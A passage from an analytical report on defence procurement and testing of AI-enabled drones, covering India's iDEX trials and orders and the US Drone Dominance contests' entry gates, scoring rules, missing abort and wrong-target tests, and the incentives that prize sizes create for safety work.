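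The service sets the trial conditions. In an ordinary purchase, it sends bidders a trial methodology with the request for proposals, stating what the testers will measure, who will measure it and what counts as a pass. A trial directive then fixes the places, dates, teams and equipment. Trial officers check that each draft requirement can be tested objectively. For the hypothetical drone, they should reject "reliable detection under foliage" and ask for a detection rate, a range and a type of net.

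Firms also influence the pass mark. Before writing a requirement, the services ask industry what is achievable, and Brigadier Navneet Tanwar, who spoke about trials at the workshop, said that firms sometimes exaggerate. The service then writes the exaggerated claim into the requirement, and the product fails. iDEX reduces this risk by developing the requirement and the prototype side by side. A Ministry of Defence amendment to the procurement rules formalises this approach for a sister programme, the Technology Development Fund. Just before the composite trial, the service turns the project's definition document into the preliminary requirement and skips the usual survey of industry. But a requirement written around a prototype may describe what the firm managed to build instead of what the troops need.

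### Certification and software

Before or alongside the user trial, a product has to satisfy the Directorate General of Quality Assurance (DGQA), the defence ministry's inspection body. DGQA's tests include exposure to heat, humidity, dust, vibration and shock, because the same equipment may have to work in deserts, on coasts and high in the mountains. Weapons and ammunition undergo further safety and ballistic tests.

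Many products fail electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that their electronics neither disturb nor are disturbed by other equipment nearby. Major General Bimalendu Mohapatra of DGQA said that otherwise capable systems often fall short because of small faults in shielding or emissions control. Different categories of drone have separate standards, so a surveillance drone and a logistics drone face different tests. These tests matter a great deal for anything that flies or connects to a military network, but they don't test performance against an enemy. A drone that passes may still lose its way when someone deliberately jams its navigation.

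Testing is lighter for software. The panel said that for products that need no physical test, the services generally accept certificates and declarations of conformity from the manufacturer. They may send software to a specialised facility if they have concerns about its function, security, use of radio frequencies or ability to work with other systems.

A declaration may be adequate for a battery controller whose behaviour an engineer can fully specify, but it is poor evidence for a recognition model. Specialist evaluation happens only if someone already has a concern. The user trial would therefore have to provide most of the evidence for the camouflage-net drone, and the project team should plan it accordingly.

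### Paying for trials, and failing them

The Army gives iDEX firms access to its ranges, facilities and equipment. Much of the remaining expense comes out of the project budget, half of which the firm funds itself. *SPARK* encourages firms to spend grants on research, prototyping, pilot use and market assessment, but does not list certification as a separate item. CENJOWS's *Policy Recommendations Report* says small firms told the workshop's organisers that certification and repeated trials often cost more than they could afford.

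A product that fails in a trial is not necessarily rejected. If the firm can correct a fault during the trial, the correction remains part of the same evaluation. Otherwise the service may order a confirmatory trial under a new directive, which concentrates on the shortcomings found in the first trial. This narrower trial is sensible for a mechanical fault such as a cracked bracket, but it is risky for learned software. Retraining a model to recognise vehicles in snow may make it worse at recognising them in dust, and a confirmatory trial held only in snow would miss the new fault. The service should rerun at least a sample of the original missions whenever the repair involves retraining.

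War can also bring a system into use before its trials are finished. The drone start-up that spent a year on its problem statement was still in a trial run in May 2025 when the government asked for its drones for Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan. Air Marshal P. K. Vohra told the workshop that other Indian systems had gone to operational areas while still in development, with their developers working beside the troops. A firm can learn more from such use than from tests on a range, but such use does not replace a trial because nobody controls the conditions or can easily count the failures.

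### From a successful trial to an order

Once a product passes the composite trial, the service can buy it, but still has to justify the quantity and settle the price. Virmani said that in iDEX's early contracts, officials wrote only that they would "strive to get you an order". They now write a minimum pilot quantity into the contract. He admitted that some innovators had received very small orders and said iDEX wanted to avoid this.

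The governing rules are the Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020, which the ministry has amended several times. According to Grevatt's *India updates defence procurement rules*, an update in July 2024 gave more support to spiral development, in which a service can buy a pilot batch of a product that is already useful but does not yet meet every requirement. The firm keeps improving the product while troops try out the first batch. Several Army projects have already taken this path.

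Spiral development suits AI, since the software will change anyway, but the service also has to decide which shortcomings can wait. Troops could accept a camouflage-net drone that flies for 25 minutes instead of 40, provided they know about it. But if the drone mistakes farm tractors for armoured vehicles, the service should not place a pilot order on the promise of a later update.

The ministry published a draft replacement, the Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026, in February 2026. It would change several things for iDEX firms:

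- The sponsoring service would have to place a pilot order of meaningful size once a prototype passes its trials, according to Pant and K.
- iDEX projects would include spiral development and five years of assured orders, as News On AIR (2026) reported. Subject experts would help to settle requirements and oversee trials.
- Trials could take place in two stages, and the services could choose the form of the quality assurance trials, according to the law firm JSA (2026). Every vendor that passed the trial evaluations would receive compensation.

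The ministry was still finalising the draft in June. On 10 November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) described the 2020 procedure as governing procurement, so firms should treat the new terms as proposals.

The user trial would matter much more if passing it committed the service to a purchase. At present, an officer who doubts a product can let it pass and then quietly decline to buy it. Under a compulsory order, the officer would have to support those doubts with test results. That would be an improvement, although services might also be tempted to write harder trials than they need or to postpone them.

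The draft also puts more weight on Indian ownership of source code. iDEX leaves a project's intellectual property with the start-up, so Indian ownership does not necessarily give government testers access to the code. If the ministry wants its testers to examine a model's training data as well as its behaviour, it would be wise to say so in the grant agreement.

### How many projects have led to orders

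By the end of 2024, iDEX had signed more than 400 development contracts, and its winners had received 31 procurement contracts worth about ₹1,567 crore. That is fewer than eight orders for every hundred projects, although the ministry had cleared over 40 prototypes for purchase. The average order was worth about ₹50 crore, more than thirty times the largest ordinary grant.

In June 2026 Virmani said that there were about 550 projects and that some 15% had "already converted". He was answering a question about procurement, and if he meant signed orders, the number of projects with orders had risen to about 80. CENJOWS's account of the same answer uses the vaguer phrase "successful outcomes", so the figure may include projects that had not reached a contract.

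Virmani added that the scheme had planned for a 20% success rate and that he expected it to eventually reach between 50% and 70%. He may be right, because many projects are still in development or trials and the contracts now promise a pilot order. With so many projects unfinished, the 15% is comparable with DIU's 56% only if both organisations treat unfinished projects in the same way. None of these percentages measures how well the products work, since a higher rate could come from better products, better funding or easier trials.

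### An AI camera for muddy water

The Indian Navy asked a start-up for a camera that would use AI to see through turbid water. During development, the two sides added an echo sounder, sonar and a metal detector, and the Navy took the combined system into service. The firm later adapted the technology for an autonomous underwater vehicle. Commodore S. K. Singh, who heads the Navy unit that works with start-ups, gave this account at a technology conference in Bengaluru and called the system world-class, according to Business Standard's *India's armed forces turn to startups to build battlefield tech at speed* (2026).

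The Navy's decision to adopt the system is evidence in its favour, since the sailors who needed it were satisfied. But "world-class" is praise, and another navy thinking of buying the camera would want figures for how murky the water was, how far away the objects were, and how often a mine-like shape reported by the software turned out to be a rock. The added sensors also make the AI harder to assess, because a diver-clearance team could succeed with the sonar and metal detector even if the camera contributed little. The autonomous vehicle needs its own trial because it will have nobody aboard to question a bad image.

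iDEX's brochure shows how rarely such figures appear. One exception is Jalasimha, a tethered underwater vehicle made by Coratia Technologies, which the brochure describes as tested at 311 metres and rated for 450. Even this brief entry lets a buyer see that the rating goes 139 metres beyond the test. Most of the AI products in the brochure come with a description of their functions and no error rate.

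### Why firms wait

Start-ups complain of scarce test facilities, long evaluations, repeated tests and, above all, delay after testing. Sai Pattabiram, who runs the drone maker Zuppa, worked with another start-up on "see-through armour", a project begun around 2018 to let tank crews see their surroundings from inside the vehicle. He told Outlook Business in 2025 that the system had been tested extensively at Army sites and ordnance factories without winning an order, and he wondered whether drone warfare had made it irrelevant. iDEX's brochure lists a product from the see-through armour challenge among its success stories.

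Officers give different reasons for the delays. Mohapatra cited incomplete test reports, missing certificates and poor training plans. Tanwar said firms misread requirements, promise more than their technology can deliver, send equipment late and fail to train the staff who bring it. He also complained that rival bidders hold up purchases with unfounded objections. In his experience, iDEX developers in particular often concentrate on the technology and leave quality assurance, electromagnetic compatibility and maintenance until the end.

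Both accounts are probably accurate, because they mostly concern different periods. The officers explain why a product takes so long to pass, and their remedies, such as designing for certification from the start, are good. They do not explain why a product that has passed should wait for an order. Business Standard's *Build first, sell later* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India's Chief of Defence Staff, General N. S. Raja Subramani, advised firms that complain of a lack of orders to "come up with an innovative product that we are compelled to buy". His advice is little help to an iDEX firm, which has already built something that a service asked for. The pilot order in the newer contracts addresses the wait for an order more directly.

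The ministry is trying to shorten testing. DGQA now accepts certificates from accredited private laboratories for tests within their approved scope, and a Defence Testing Portal is meant to make facilities easier to use. Trial officers want to drop duplicate tests and run others in parallel. DGQA also plans a National Integrated Test Facility, which would offer simulation and physical tests for a wide range of military equipment. In November 2026 an Air Force officer who works with start-ups in Bengaluru was still calling for centralised test facilities. More laboratories will help firms with shielding and vibration tests, but they will help less with recognition software, whose trials need varied terrain, realistic targets and available soldiers.

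The Army has a quicter way to look at products that firms have already developed. In a "no cost, no commitment" demonstration, a unit tests the product against the maker's own claims, and the Army promises nothing in return. The Army held about 200 of these demonstrations for 135 products in roughly eighteen months, and recommended nearly half of the products. Army formations have bought around 50 recommended products since 2024, some through emergency purchases. The firm pays for the demonstration and partly sets its own standard, since a modest claim is easier to meet. This may still be the better route for a firm that has a finished drone and doesn't want to work through six milestones.

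### The order of steps compared

The Indian route requires user trials more consistently than either American route. An iDEX firm normally has to submit a working prototype for trial by the service that may buy it, which judges the result against a military requirement, whereas a DIU or AFWERX project can lead to a production award without any test by the troops who will use the product.

The drawback of India's approach is delay. In Drone Dominance, the contest results determined the orders, while an iDEX firm may wait months or years between passing its trial and delivering its first batch. By then, the drones may run a recognition model several versions newer than the one soldiers tested, in which case the service will need to test the new version.

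## Setting entry gates and scoring rules: the Drone Dominance contests

The Drone Dominance contest rules largely determined which drones American troops would receive. They specified which faults eliminated a drone and which only lowered its score. They served the same purpose as the success criteria in a DIU agreement or the trial directive in an Indian user trial.

The $1.1 billion programme belongs to the Office of the Secretary of War, not to a single service. According to Autonomy Global, it comes under DIU, whose deputy director, Travis Metz, leads it. The Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon body responsible for test ranges, runs each contest, known as a Gauntlet. The Crane Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center handles the contracting, and firms apply through NSTXL, a technology consortium. Two contractors, KBR and Scientific Research Corporation, advise the evaluators.

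On paper, this separates the people who run the flights from those who sign the orders. The separation seems less clear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, which reports on a trade show session in May 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt of the Test Resource Management Center, explaining the second contest to firms there, said, "I'm awarding three to five per mission." The remark was informal, but the published rules give no role to DOT&E or to any service's operational test agency.

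### The four stages of Phase II

Phase II, held between May and September 2026, had four stages, each more expensive than the last. The first was an application, due on 8 May. S2MARTS asked for proof that the firm had a working factory, including six photographs of it and purchase or work orders from the past year. Firms also sent a parts list, safety paperwork for the payload and a video of up to two minutes showing the payload armed and then made safe. They also described the drone, but the description was used only to help the test team plan and was not scored. For the most part, a firm only had to state that it believed its drone would meet the entry requirements.

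The second stage, the qualifier, took place in June at Camp Grayling, Michigan. According to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 49 companies took part with 79 systems, and each company brought 20 drones. The firms' own pilots flew the drones through test lanes of increasing difficulty, at the firms' expense, and officials ranked the results. Company pilots are a reasonable choice for a first screening, because if a drone cannot get through a window with its maker's best pilot at the controls, an infantryman is unlikely to do better. A good result is much weaker evidence of how the drone will perform for an infantryman.

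Under the rules, about ten firms in each mission were to advance to the third stage, a paid order for 120 drones with ground equipment, night-vision systems and payloads. Firms had to deliver everything at least two weeks before the final or lose both their place and their payment. The order was mainly a test of manufacturing, but it also improved the evidence from the final, because the military operators trained and competed with drones from that delivery. These drones were close to the factory's normal output, whereas a firm can hand-build and tune a single aircraft for a demonstration.

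Gauntlet II, the fourth stage, was the first in which military operators flew the drones. About a week beforehand, each firm had roughly three days to train several teams. Once the scenarios began, the firms could not expect to speak to the operators. About five firms in each mission stood to win orders.

The rules allowed for design changes after the orders as well as improvements before the final. If a change affected how troops operate or maintain the drone, the rules required firms to send updated manuals but did not require a new test.

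### Gates, scores and features of interest

A gate is a requirement that an entrant must meet whatever its other strengths. With a score, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so a fast drone with poor accuracy might still beat a slow one that rarely misses. An organiser should therefore make a requirement a gate if no amount of speed or convenience would excuse failing it. S2MARTS's rules divide into gates and scores as follows.

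| Treatment | Requirements | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry gate | Safe and stable flight; a trainer payload that shows whether it is safe or armed; a wireless command link; parts from permitted sources | Officials may dismiss the firm from the qualifier at once |
| Minimum mission | Long range: fly at least 10 km. Close quarters: enter a building through a window and reach the next room, amid radio signals like a city's | Officials dismiss a firm that fails |
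| Scored | Strike accuracy, speed of deployment, tempo, mental burden on the operator, performance under jamming; operators' opinions; supply chain; production capacity | Determines the ranking |
| "Particular interest" | Target recognition; action after the link is lost; several drones per operator; open data feeds | Optional, but may help a firm stand out |

The trainer payload is a reusable, non-explosive copy of the warhead, fitted with a safe-and-arm device, which prevents a warhead from detonating too early. The gate therefore checks that a drone can carry and operate its weapon, without exposing anyone at the qualifier to explosives.

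Some of the entry gates are vague or undemanding. The requirement for "safe and stable flight" does not specify a wind speed or number of flights. The 10 km minimum is half the longest range in the long-range mission, and the rule setting it does not mention jamming. The close-quarters minimum includes ordinary urban radio interference, which is easier to cope with than deliberate jamming. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable also had to fly without it, a sensible check because they might otherwise have had only one means of control.

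The supply-chain gate was much more detailed. It barred batteries and motors from China and other listed countries, and officials checked parts lists against a published schedule. This protects the United States from losing its suppliers in a war, but has little to do with whether a drone finds the right target.

For the scored part, the rules called performance under jamming or without satellite navigation "paramount" and said that accuracy, tempo and similar qualities would be weighted heavily, but gave no percentages. Operators also reported on how easy each drone was to set up, fly and carry, and on its military value. Metz said that in the first contest one question to operators, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. That makes it a useful summary of how a drone handles, but an operator who never had to call off an attack cannot judge whether the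 drone would abort on command.

AI enters the rules through the features of particular interest. S2MARTS expected drones with advanced features to do better than simple ones that a pilot steers by hand all the way to the target. It grouped automatic target recognition with pixel locking, in which the operator marks an object on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. With pixel locking, the operator may choose a tank and the lock may slip to the car beside it, whereas recognition software may propose the car in the first place. The rules treated both features as ways to make attacks faster or more accurate and did not require separate evidence on each.

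They also preferred ground equipment that sends out live video and a record of the drone's position. For autonomous drones, this would have been better as an entry requirement. Without a record of what the software did, a judge who sees a hit may not know whether it was due to the operator or the software.

A firm that passed the gates could also request time in a separate lane to show abilities that the standard lanes did not cover, and evaluators could consider the results. This is a good way to discover something unexpected but a weak basis for ranking, because the firm chooses the task and its rivals do not attempt it.

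### Wrong targets, lost links and failed aborts

Three failures matter especially in a drone that carries explosives and makes some of its own decisions: it may hit the wrong thing, behave dangerously after losing contact, or continue an attack that its operator has called off. The gates in the Phase II rules do not directly cover any of these, and the published scoring criteria do not list them as failures.

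The closest wording on wrong targets is in the description of the long-range scenarios, which required operators to "correctly identify and track enemy assets". Strike accuracy was also scored, but the rules do not define it, so it could mean hitting the point the operator aimed at or hitting a legitimate target. A drone that hit an ambulance its operator had aimed at would be accurate only in the first sense. The rules also do not mention friendly troops, civilians or decoys on the range, or any penalty for striking them. This omission matters most for close-quarters drones, whose main targets are people inside buildings.

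The rules treat loss of contact mainly as something a good drone should overcome. They set no limit on how long or how far a drone may continue its mission after the link fails, and they do not require it to land, turn back or make its warhead safe. They also do not distinguish between a drone that loses the signal in the last few seconds, after an operator has locked it onto a tank, and one that loses the signal on the way out and searches for a target by itself.

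The rules address aborts only through the payload requirements. Phase II drones had to carry either a payload from the preferred list in the Drone Dominance Program's munitions prize or one that met the same requirements. These requirements included arming on command, a timer that keeps the warhead safe until the drone is clear of its launcher, and "mission termination or sterilization logic". Sterilising a munition means disabling it so that it cannot go off.

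This provides limited protection. The requirements do not specify what triggers the logic, which could be an operator's order, a timer or a flat battery. The word "or" suggests that disabling the warhead would be enough without ending the flight, but a drone with a disabled warhead can still crash into the person it was chasing. Neither set of rules includes a test in which judges record whether a drone breaks off an attack when an operator orders it to.

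Despite these omissions, the judges may have deducted points for such failures under an unpublished criterion, and the range's safety officers probably had rules about drones that lost contact. The munitions also needed separate safety approval before the final. But an engineer designing a drone in May could see possible credit for continuing after a lost link and none for stopping.

Organisers could have run the missing tests with existing technology. The drones already carried trainer payloads, so they could have ordered an abort at an unannounced moment in some attacks, cut the link before target selection in others, and parked a friendly vehicle next to an enemy one. Abort and lost-link failures would suit a gate because they are easy to observe and hard to excuse. Wrong-target strikes are harder to gate because even a good operator will sometimes make a mistake, so organisers would have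 to set a tolerable rate or at least publish the count.

### Hidden scenarios and unpublished scoring

Firms did not know the full range of scenarios before Gauntlet II, which is good practice for any test and especially for machine-learning software. A firm that knew it would face three particular trucks on a particular road could train its model on hundreds of pictures of those trucks. Its drone would then do very well in the contest and perhaps badly everywhere else. Hidden scenarios make this harder, although firms knew the broad types of target and the distances, and had already flown the lanes at Camp Grayling.

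The scoring method was also secret, and S2MARTS said it would remain so. The programme promised a public leaderboard without the underlying calculations, and losing firms received no debriefing. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, named the two highest-scoring companies, but the leaderboard does not show how much of a firm's lead came from accuracy, from operators liking the controls, or from having a better factory.

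Organisers have reason to keep the weights secret before the contest. If firms knew that tempo was worth 30% of the marks, some would save seconds by removing a step in which the operator confirms the target. This reason is weaker after the contest, since the organisers could publish the weights and the separate scores for each category, then change the weights and scenarios for the next round. They may worry that detailed results would show an enemy which drones are vulnerable to which kind of jamming, and this is a fair reason to withhold some figures from the public. But it does not justify withholding a firm's own results from that firm, which needs them to correct its software, or withholding the full results from the units that will fly the drones.

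The rules allowed the government to choose whichever entries were most advantageous "when all factors are considered", even if they did not meet all the objectives. A complete score sheet might therefore not explain every award.

A separate DIU contest for longer-range attack drones is more open about its scoring. *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, under the solicitation published in November, DIU will rank entries by cost per effect, roughly the cost of each successful strike, including the launcher, ground station and software. Firms know what to aim for, and an outsider with the test data could check the ranking. But publishing the formula also makes its definitions more important. If hitting the wrong vehicle counts as an effect, or only as a miss, firms have no special reason to prevent it.

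### What changed between phases

In the simpler Phase I, officials cut hundreds of submissions to 25 firms by paper review, then held the first Gauntlet at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes how operators with only two hours' training attacked a stationary target up to 10 km away, first with one drone and then with several at once. They then searched for and attacked targets in an urban area within about 5 km. Company pilots flew an optional test with live munitions.

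In Phase II the organisers corrected several of Phase I's weaknesses. They replaced selection on paper with the flown qualifier, which gave firms with good drones but poor proposals a better chance. Phase I had favoured a single drone that did well at both long range and close quarters, but an aircraft large enough to carry a heavy warhead a long way is awkward in a corridor. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reported that firms could now enter different drones for the two missions, and that the long-range distance had doubled to 20 km. The new rules also added moving targets and scored the operator's mental burden.

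In the spring, Metz said that autonomy and advanced communications would become "table stakes", meaning that every serious entrant would need them. Many of the successful attacks at Fort Benning had already used some automatic guidance in the final approach. The published rules still kept autonomy optional, which was probably wise, because requiring it without testing for its errors would have pushed firms to install immature software to pass the entry gate.

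In July the programme added an intermediate contest, Phase 2.5, for "reusable bomber/dropper platforms" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon adds 'bombers' to Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New 'Gauntlet' Mission C Competition* describes these as heavier drones that drop several munitions on targets more than 9 miles away and fly repeated missions. The contest was due in October, but DroneLife's *Dual Use* reported that it had moved to November. Reusable drones must return after each mission, so even an organiser interested only in cost has a reason to test what they do when they lose contact.

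The organisers issued the Phase III rules on 28 September 2026, later revised them, and closed applications on 13 October. According to the summary in NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the two missions continue as Deep Strike and Close-Quarters Battle, with more complex scenarios that include underground spaces. Firms must be able to fit government-supplied munitions as well as commercial ones. The standard path starts with a pitch deck and a live flight evaluation, so officials again review a presentation, as in Phase I, but now with a flight. Firms that advance enter a "production sprint" and deliver drones for Gauntlet III.

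Eligible winners of Gauntlet II have a separate path. Repeating a basic flight test may be unnecessary for a drone that military operators flew in the summer, depending on how much the firm has since changed the drone and its software.

The most interesting change for safety is in the documents that accompany the new rules. They include one called "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and a guide to the data a firm must provide for "Weaponized UAS Safety Concurrence" (UAS means unmanned aircraft system). Phase II asked for safety paperwork on the payload but had no named attachment on software safety. The organisers have evidently started to treat software as a possible source of danger in its own right. Written safety data would still be weaker evidence than a flight in which the operator orders an abort and the drone carries it out.

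Under the programme's original plan, errors in later rankings would be more serious. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described cutting the number of suppliers from 12 to five over the four phases while increasing the number of drones from 30,000 to 150,000. If the organisers keep to anything like that plan, a fault that the judges miss in the last phase could be in tens of thousands of drones.

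### The "60 percent solution"

At the trade show in May, the programme's representatives defended buying imperfect drones, saying they had been "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and to work out the rest later. They were expressing a preference for something useful now over something excellent in several years, not setting a pass mark.

The case for this preference is fairly strong. Small drones go out of date quickly, and Burkardt said battlefield feedback changes their requirements about every 45 days. Metz did not know how many small drones the United States would need in a major war, but said it was far more than it had. Troops cannot develop tactics or training for a weapon they do not have. Early orders also give manufacturers a reason to invest. West, DIU's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first order of 30,000 drones would combine demand and create opportunities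 for industry. Firms that lose can enter again, and the organisers can raise the standard each time, as they did between February and August. One-way attack drones are also cheap and used only once, so a mediocre batch does not burden the force for decades as a mediocre fighter aircraft would.

The main objection is that the missing 40% could be anything. Troops can discover a shortfall in range, battery life or ease of packing in an afternoon and plan around it, but they may not discover that a drone cannot tell an enemy truck from a friendly one until someone dies. A commander cannot learn which kind of shortfall a drone has from a contest that measures speed and hits but does not clearly count dangerous failures.

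Improvement in later rounds only partly answers this objection. Phase II winners had up to five months to deliver, more than three of Burkardt's 45-day cycles, so some drones would reach troops well after the organisers had learned what was wrong with them. New software can fix some faults in drones already delivered, if someone tests it. A quick contest also does not guarantee quick delivery. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reported in August that winners of the first contest were delivering late because they could not get enough parts. Some of that waiting time could have gone into more testing.

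Other critics argue that the United States is concentrating on buying drones while its adversaries master the software that commands them (summarised in Small Wars Journal, 2026). Their proposed remedies include building AI evaluation into the system and having the government own the software layer that coordinates the drones. They want to change Drone Dominance rather than end it, because they regard it as one of the closest things the Pentagon has to a programme that could deliver these reforms.

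A contest can move quickly and still enforce strict requirements if there are few of them. The organisers were willing to reject a drone in June because its motor came from the wrong country, and they still held the final in the summer. They could also reject a drone that fails to abort, while leaving range, weight and battery life to improve from one phase to the next.

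## Working out what the prize rewards

A firm preparing for a contest will usually assign its engineers to whatever improves its chance of an order. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using a worker with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. If the employer pays for results on the measurable task, the worker shifts effort to it from the other tasks, even if those matter more. In one of their examples, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may raise the scores at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture.

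Holmström and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for the same time and attention, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards for the others should be. Sometimes the employer's best option is a fixed wage. They also argued for giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

In a drone contest, mission performance competes with safety evidence, meaning test records that show how often a drone attacks the wrong target or ignores an order to stop. The Drone Dominance judges measured mission performance in detail, but the published criteria did not mention such evidence, so firms could not respond to any unannounced penalty for lacking it.

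### What one place was worth

S2MARTS posted quantities and prices in advance, so any firm could work out what a better result would earn. Moving up one place meant selling another 1,000 drones, worth $4.5 million in the long-range category. At least 60% of the drones had to come with a $3,250 munition, and that minimum added $1.95 million, for a total of $6.45 million. Close-quarters drones cost $3,500 each, so moving up one place in that category was worth $5.45 million with the same share of munitions.

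| Final place | Drones | Long-range order, with minimum munitions | Close-quarters order, with minimum munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8,000 | $51.6 million | $43.6 million |
| 2nd | 7,000 | $45.2 million | $38.2 million |
| 3rd | 6,000 | $38.7 million | $32.7 million |
| 4th | 5,000 | $32.3 million | $27.3 million |
| 5th | 4,000 | $25.8 million | $21.8 million |
| 6th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest drop in sales was between fifth and sixth place. A long-range firm that slipped from fifth to sixth lost $25.8 million in sales, compared with $6.45 million for one that slipped from first to second. Six of the 11 long-range models at Fort Carson finished below fifth.

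The orders after Gauntlet II matched the posted quantities. Terrill reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a Californian start-up that came first in close quarters and third at long range. That total combines 8,000 for the first place and 6,000 for the third. Perennial Autonomy came first at long range and received an order for 8,000.

At the posted prices, the Neros order comes to $82.3 million with the minimum share of munitions and $100.5 million with a munition for every drone. Sacra's *Neros*, a profile by an investment research firm, values the order at over $100 million, including explosive payloads, so Neros probably agreed to arm nearly all its drones. For a firm that does this, one place at long range is worth $7.75 million, although part of the munitions money goes to the warhead maker.

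Firms could not count on these sums, because the rules let the government change the quantities. In June, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that orders from the first Gauntlet totalled 20,000 drones, 10,000 fewer than forecast, partly because the third-placed company had not yet received a contract.

There is some evidence that competing for orders improves performance on what the judges measure. Officials quoted by Harper said that every long-range model at Fort Carson reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 km. The new qualifier and the separate long-range category probably helped too, but firms knew that range would count, and it increased a great deal in about six months.

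### A firm with ten weeks to spend

A simple model shows how the size of the orders can affect safety work. Suppose a long-range firm has ten weeks before the final and one engineering team, which can either improve the drone's mission score or produce safety evidence. The firm makes a profit of a tenth of its sales, so finishing one place higher is worth $645,000 to it. The first week of mission work adds ten percentage points to its chance of doing so, the second adds nine, and so on down to one point for the tenth, because the engineers start with the fixes that help most. Apart from the value of a place, these figures are invented.

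Let *V* be the profit at stake and *r* the firm's gain from a week of safety work. The *m*th week of mission work is worth *V* × (11 − *m*)/100. The firm does mission work as long as the next week of it is worth more than *r*, and spends any remaining weeks on safety.

Safety work has value to the firm even if the sponsor ignores it, because it may prevent an accident that would ruin the firm's reputation. Suppose that makes *r* $5,000. The tenth week of mission work is still worth more, at $6,450, so the firm spends all ten weeks on its score, even if its managers care about safety.

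If the sponsor pays $15,000 for each week of safety work, *r* rises to $20,000. An eighth week of mission work would bring in only $19,350, so the firm spends seven weeks on mission work and three on safety. The sponsor pays $45,000 for the evidence from those three weeks.

| Situation | Value of one percentage point | Gain from a week of safety work | Weeks on mission score | Weeks on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
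| One place at stake, no payment for safety | $6,450 | $5,000 | 10 | 0 |
| One place at stake, $15,000 a week for safety | $6,450 | $20,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Gap between places halved, no payment for safety | $3,225 | $5,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Fifth place at stake, $15,000 a week for safety | $25,800 | $20,000 | 10 | 0 |

If the difference in order size between one place and the next is halved to 500 drones, firms do a week of safety work without any payment for it. This is Holmström and Milgrom's argument for weaker incentives, although smaller differences between orders would also give firms less reason to extend their drones' range.

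A firm competing for fifth place has $2.58 million of profit at stake. Even its last week of mission work is worth $25,800, so a payment of $15,000 a week for safety work does not change its plans. The sponsor would have to offer more than $72,400 a week to get the same three weeks of safety work. Firms near the cut-off therefore have the least reason to spend time on safety, yet whichever of them finishes fifth will supply troops with 4,000 drones.

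The model leaves out several things that reduce the problem. Some engineering improves both score and safety, since a drone that keeps its lock on the right vehicle scores better and endangers fewer bystanders. A rich firm can hire more engineers instead of choosing between tasks. Neros, for example, raised $250 million from investors in August 2026. Firms that want to compete in later phases also have a reputation to protect. But an abort function may add nothing to the score, and neither will 200 recorded test flights that the organisers didn't request. New engineers also need time to learn a drone's software, and a firm can't pay for more weeks before the final.

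### Paying for speed

After the contest, payment depends partly on on-time delivery. Phase II winners must deliver half their drones within two and a half months of the order and the rest within five months. The government pays 20% less for drones and munitions that arrive between five and eight months after the order, and may cancel anything not delivered by then. On a first-place long-range order, the penalty is $10.3 million if everything is late and $5.16 million if only the second half is.

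Suppose the first-place firm discovers in the fourth month that its drones sometimes ignore an abort command, and that a proper repair would make the second half of the order six weeks late. The repair would cost it $5.16 million in penalties, while the published terms set no deduction for delivering the drones with the fault. Inspectors might notice the fault and reject the drones, but the firm has to weigh that risk against a certain penalty. Many firms would make the repair anyway, but a sponsor should not charge them $5 million for doing so.

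The rules let a winner accept a smaller order than its rank allowed, down to 4,000 drones, and S2MARTS advised firms to take only what they could deliver on time. But a long-range firm that took a smaller order to leave time for testing would give up $6.45 million for every 1,000 drones it declined.

After the first Gauntlet, Neros gained more orders by delivering promptly than it would have by ranking higher. According to Roblin, the original orders ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones depending on rank. Neros delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. Sacra reports a second bonus order for 800, which the Pentagon took from competitors that had missed their deadlines. The bonuses totalled 2,800 drones, more than Neros's original order and nearly twice the difference between the largest and smallest original orders. At the planned first-phase price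 of $5,000 a drone, they were worth $14 million.

Penalties and bonuses can influence only what a firm controls. By 25 August, according to Roblin, the 11 winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, and only three firms had finished, probably because parts were scarce. A firm that is waiting for a supplier's motors can still save time by shortening its own tests. Government inspection provides some protection against shortened tests. Three firms' deliveries were all awaiting inspection in August, which could mean that officials had found faults or that the paperwork was slow.

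Falling prices may add to the pressure. The U.S. Army described a planned drop from $5,000 to $2,300 a drone over the four phases. If manufacturing costs don't fall as quickly, firms will have less to spend on tests they aren't paid to run.

### A prize that pays for a safety review

In its munitions contest, the Lethality Prize Challenge, the Drone Dominance Program promised each winner $10,000 in cash and a government-funded joint weapon safety review, which it valued at about $500,000. It planned to choose up to five winners and put them on a list of preferred suppliers for the drone makers in Phase II.

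Winners still had to supply, at their own expense, ten live and ten training payloads of every type they offered. At the Phase II price, 20 payloads would cost $65,000, more than six times the cash prize. A firm with separate warheads for use against people, equipment and armour would need 60 payloads, worth $195,000. With the free review, even that firm would be more than $300,000 ahead.

In this contest the sponsor made safety work cheaper instead of offering a larger reward for it. A small warhead maker that could not find half a million dollars could still get its product reviewed. It also had a commercial reason to finish that mattered far more than the $10,000. Live payloads needed safety approval or a waiver before the final, and Phase II winners would need munitions for at least 60% of their drones. On 60,000 drones, that comes to 36,000 munitions worth $117 million.

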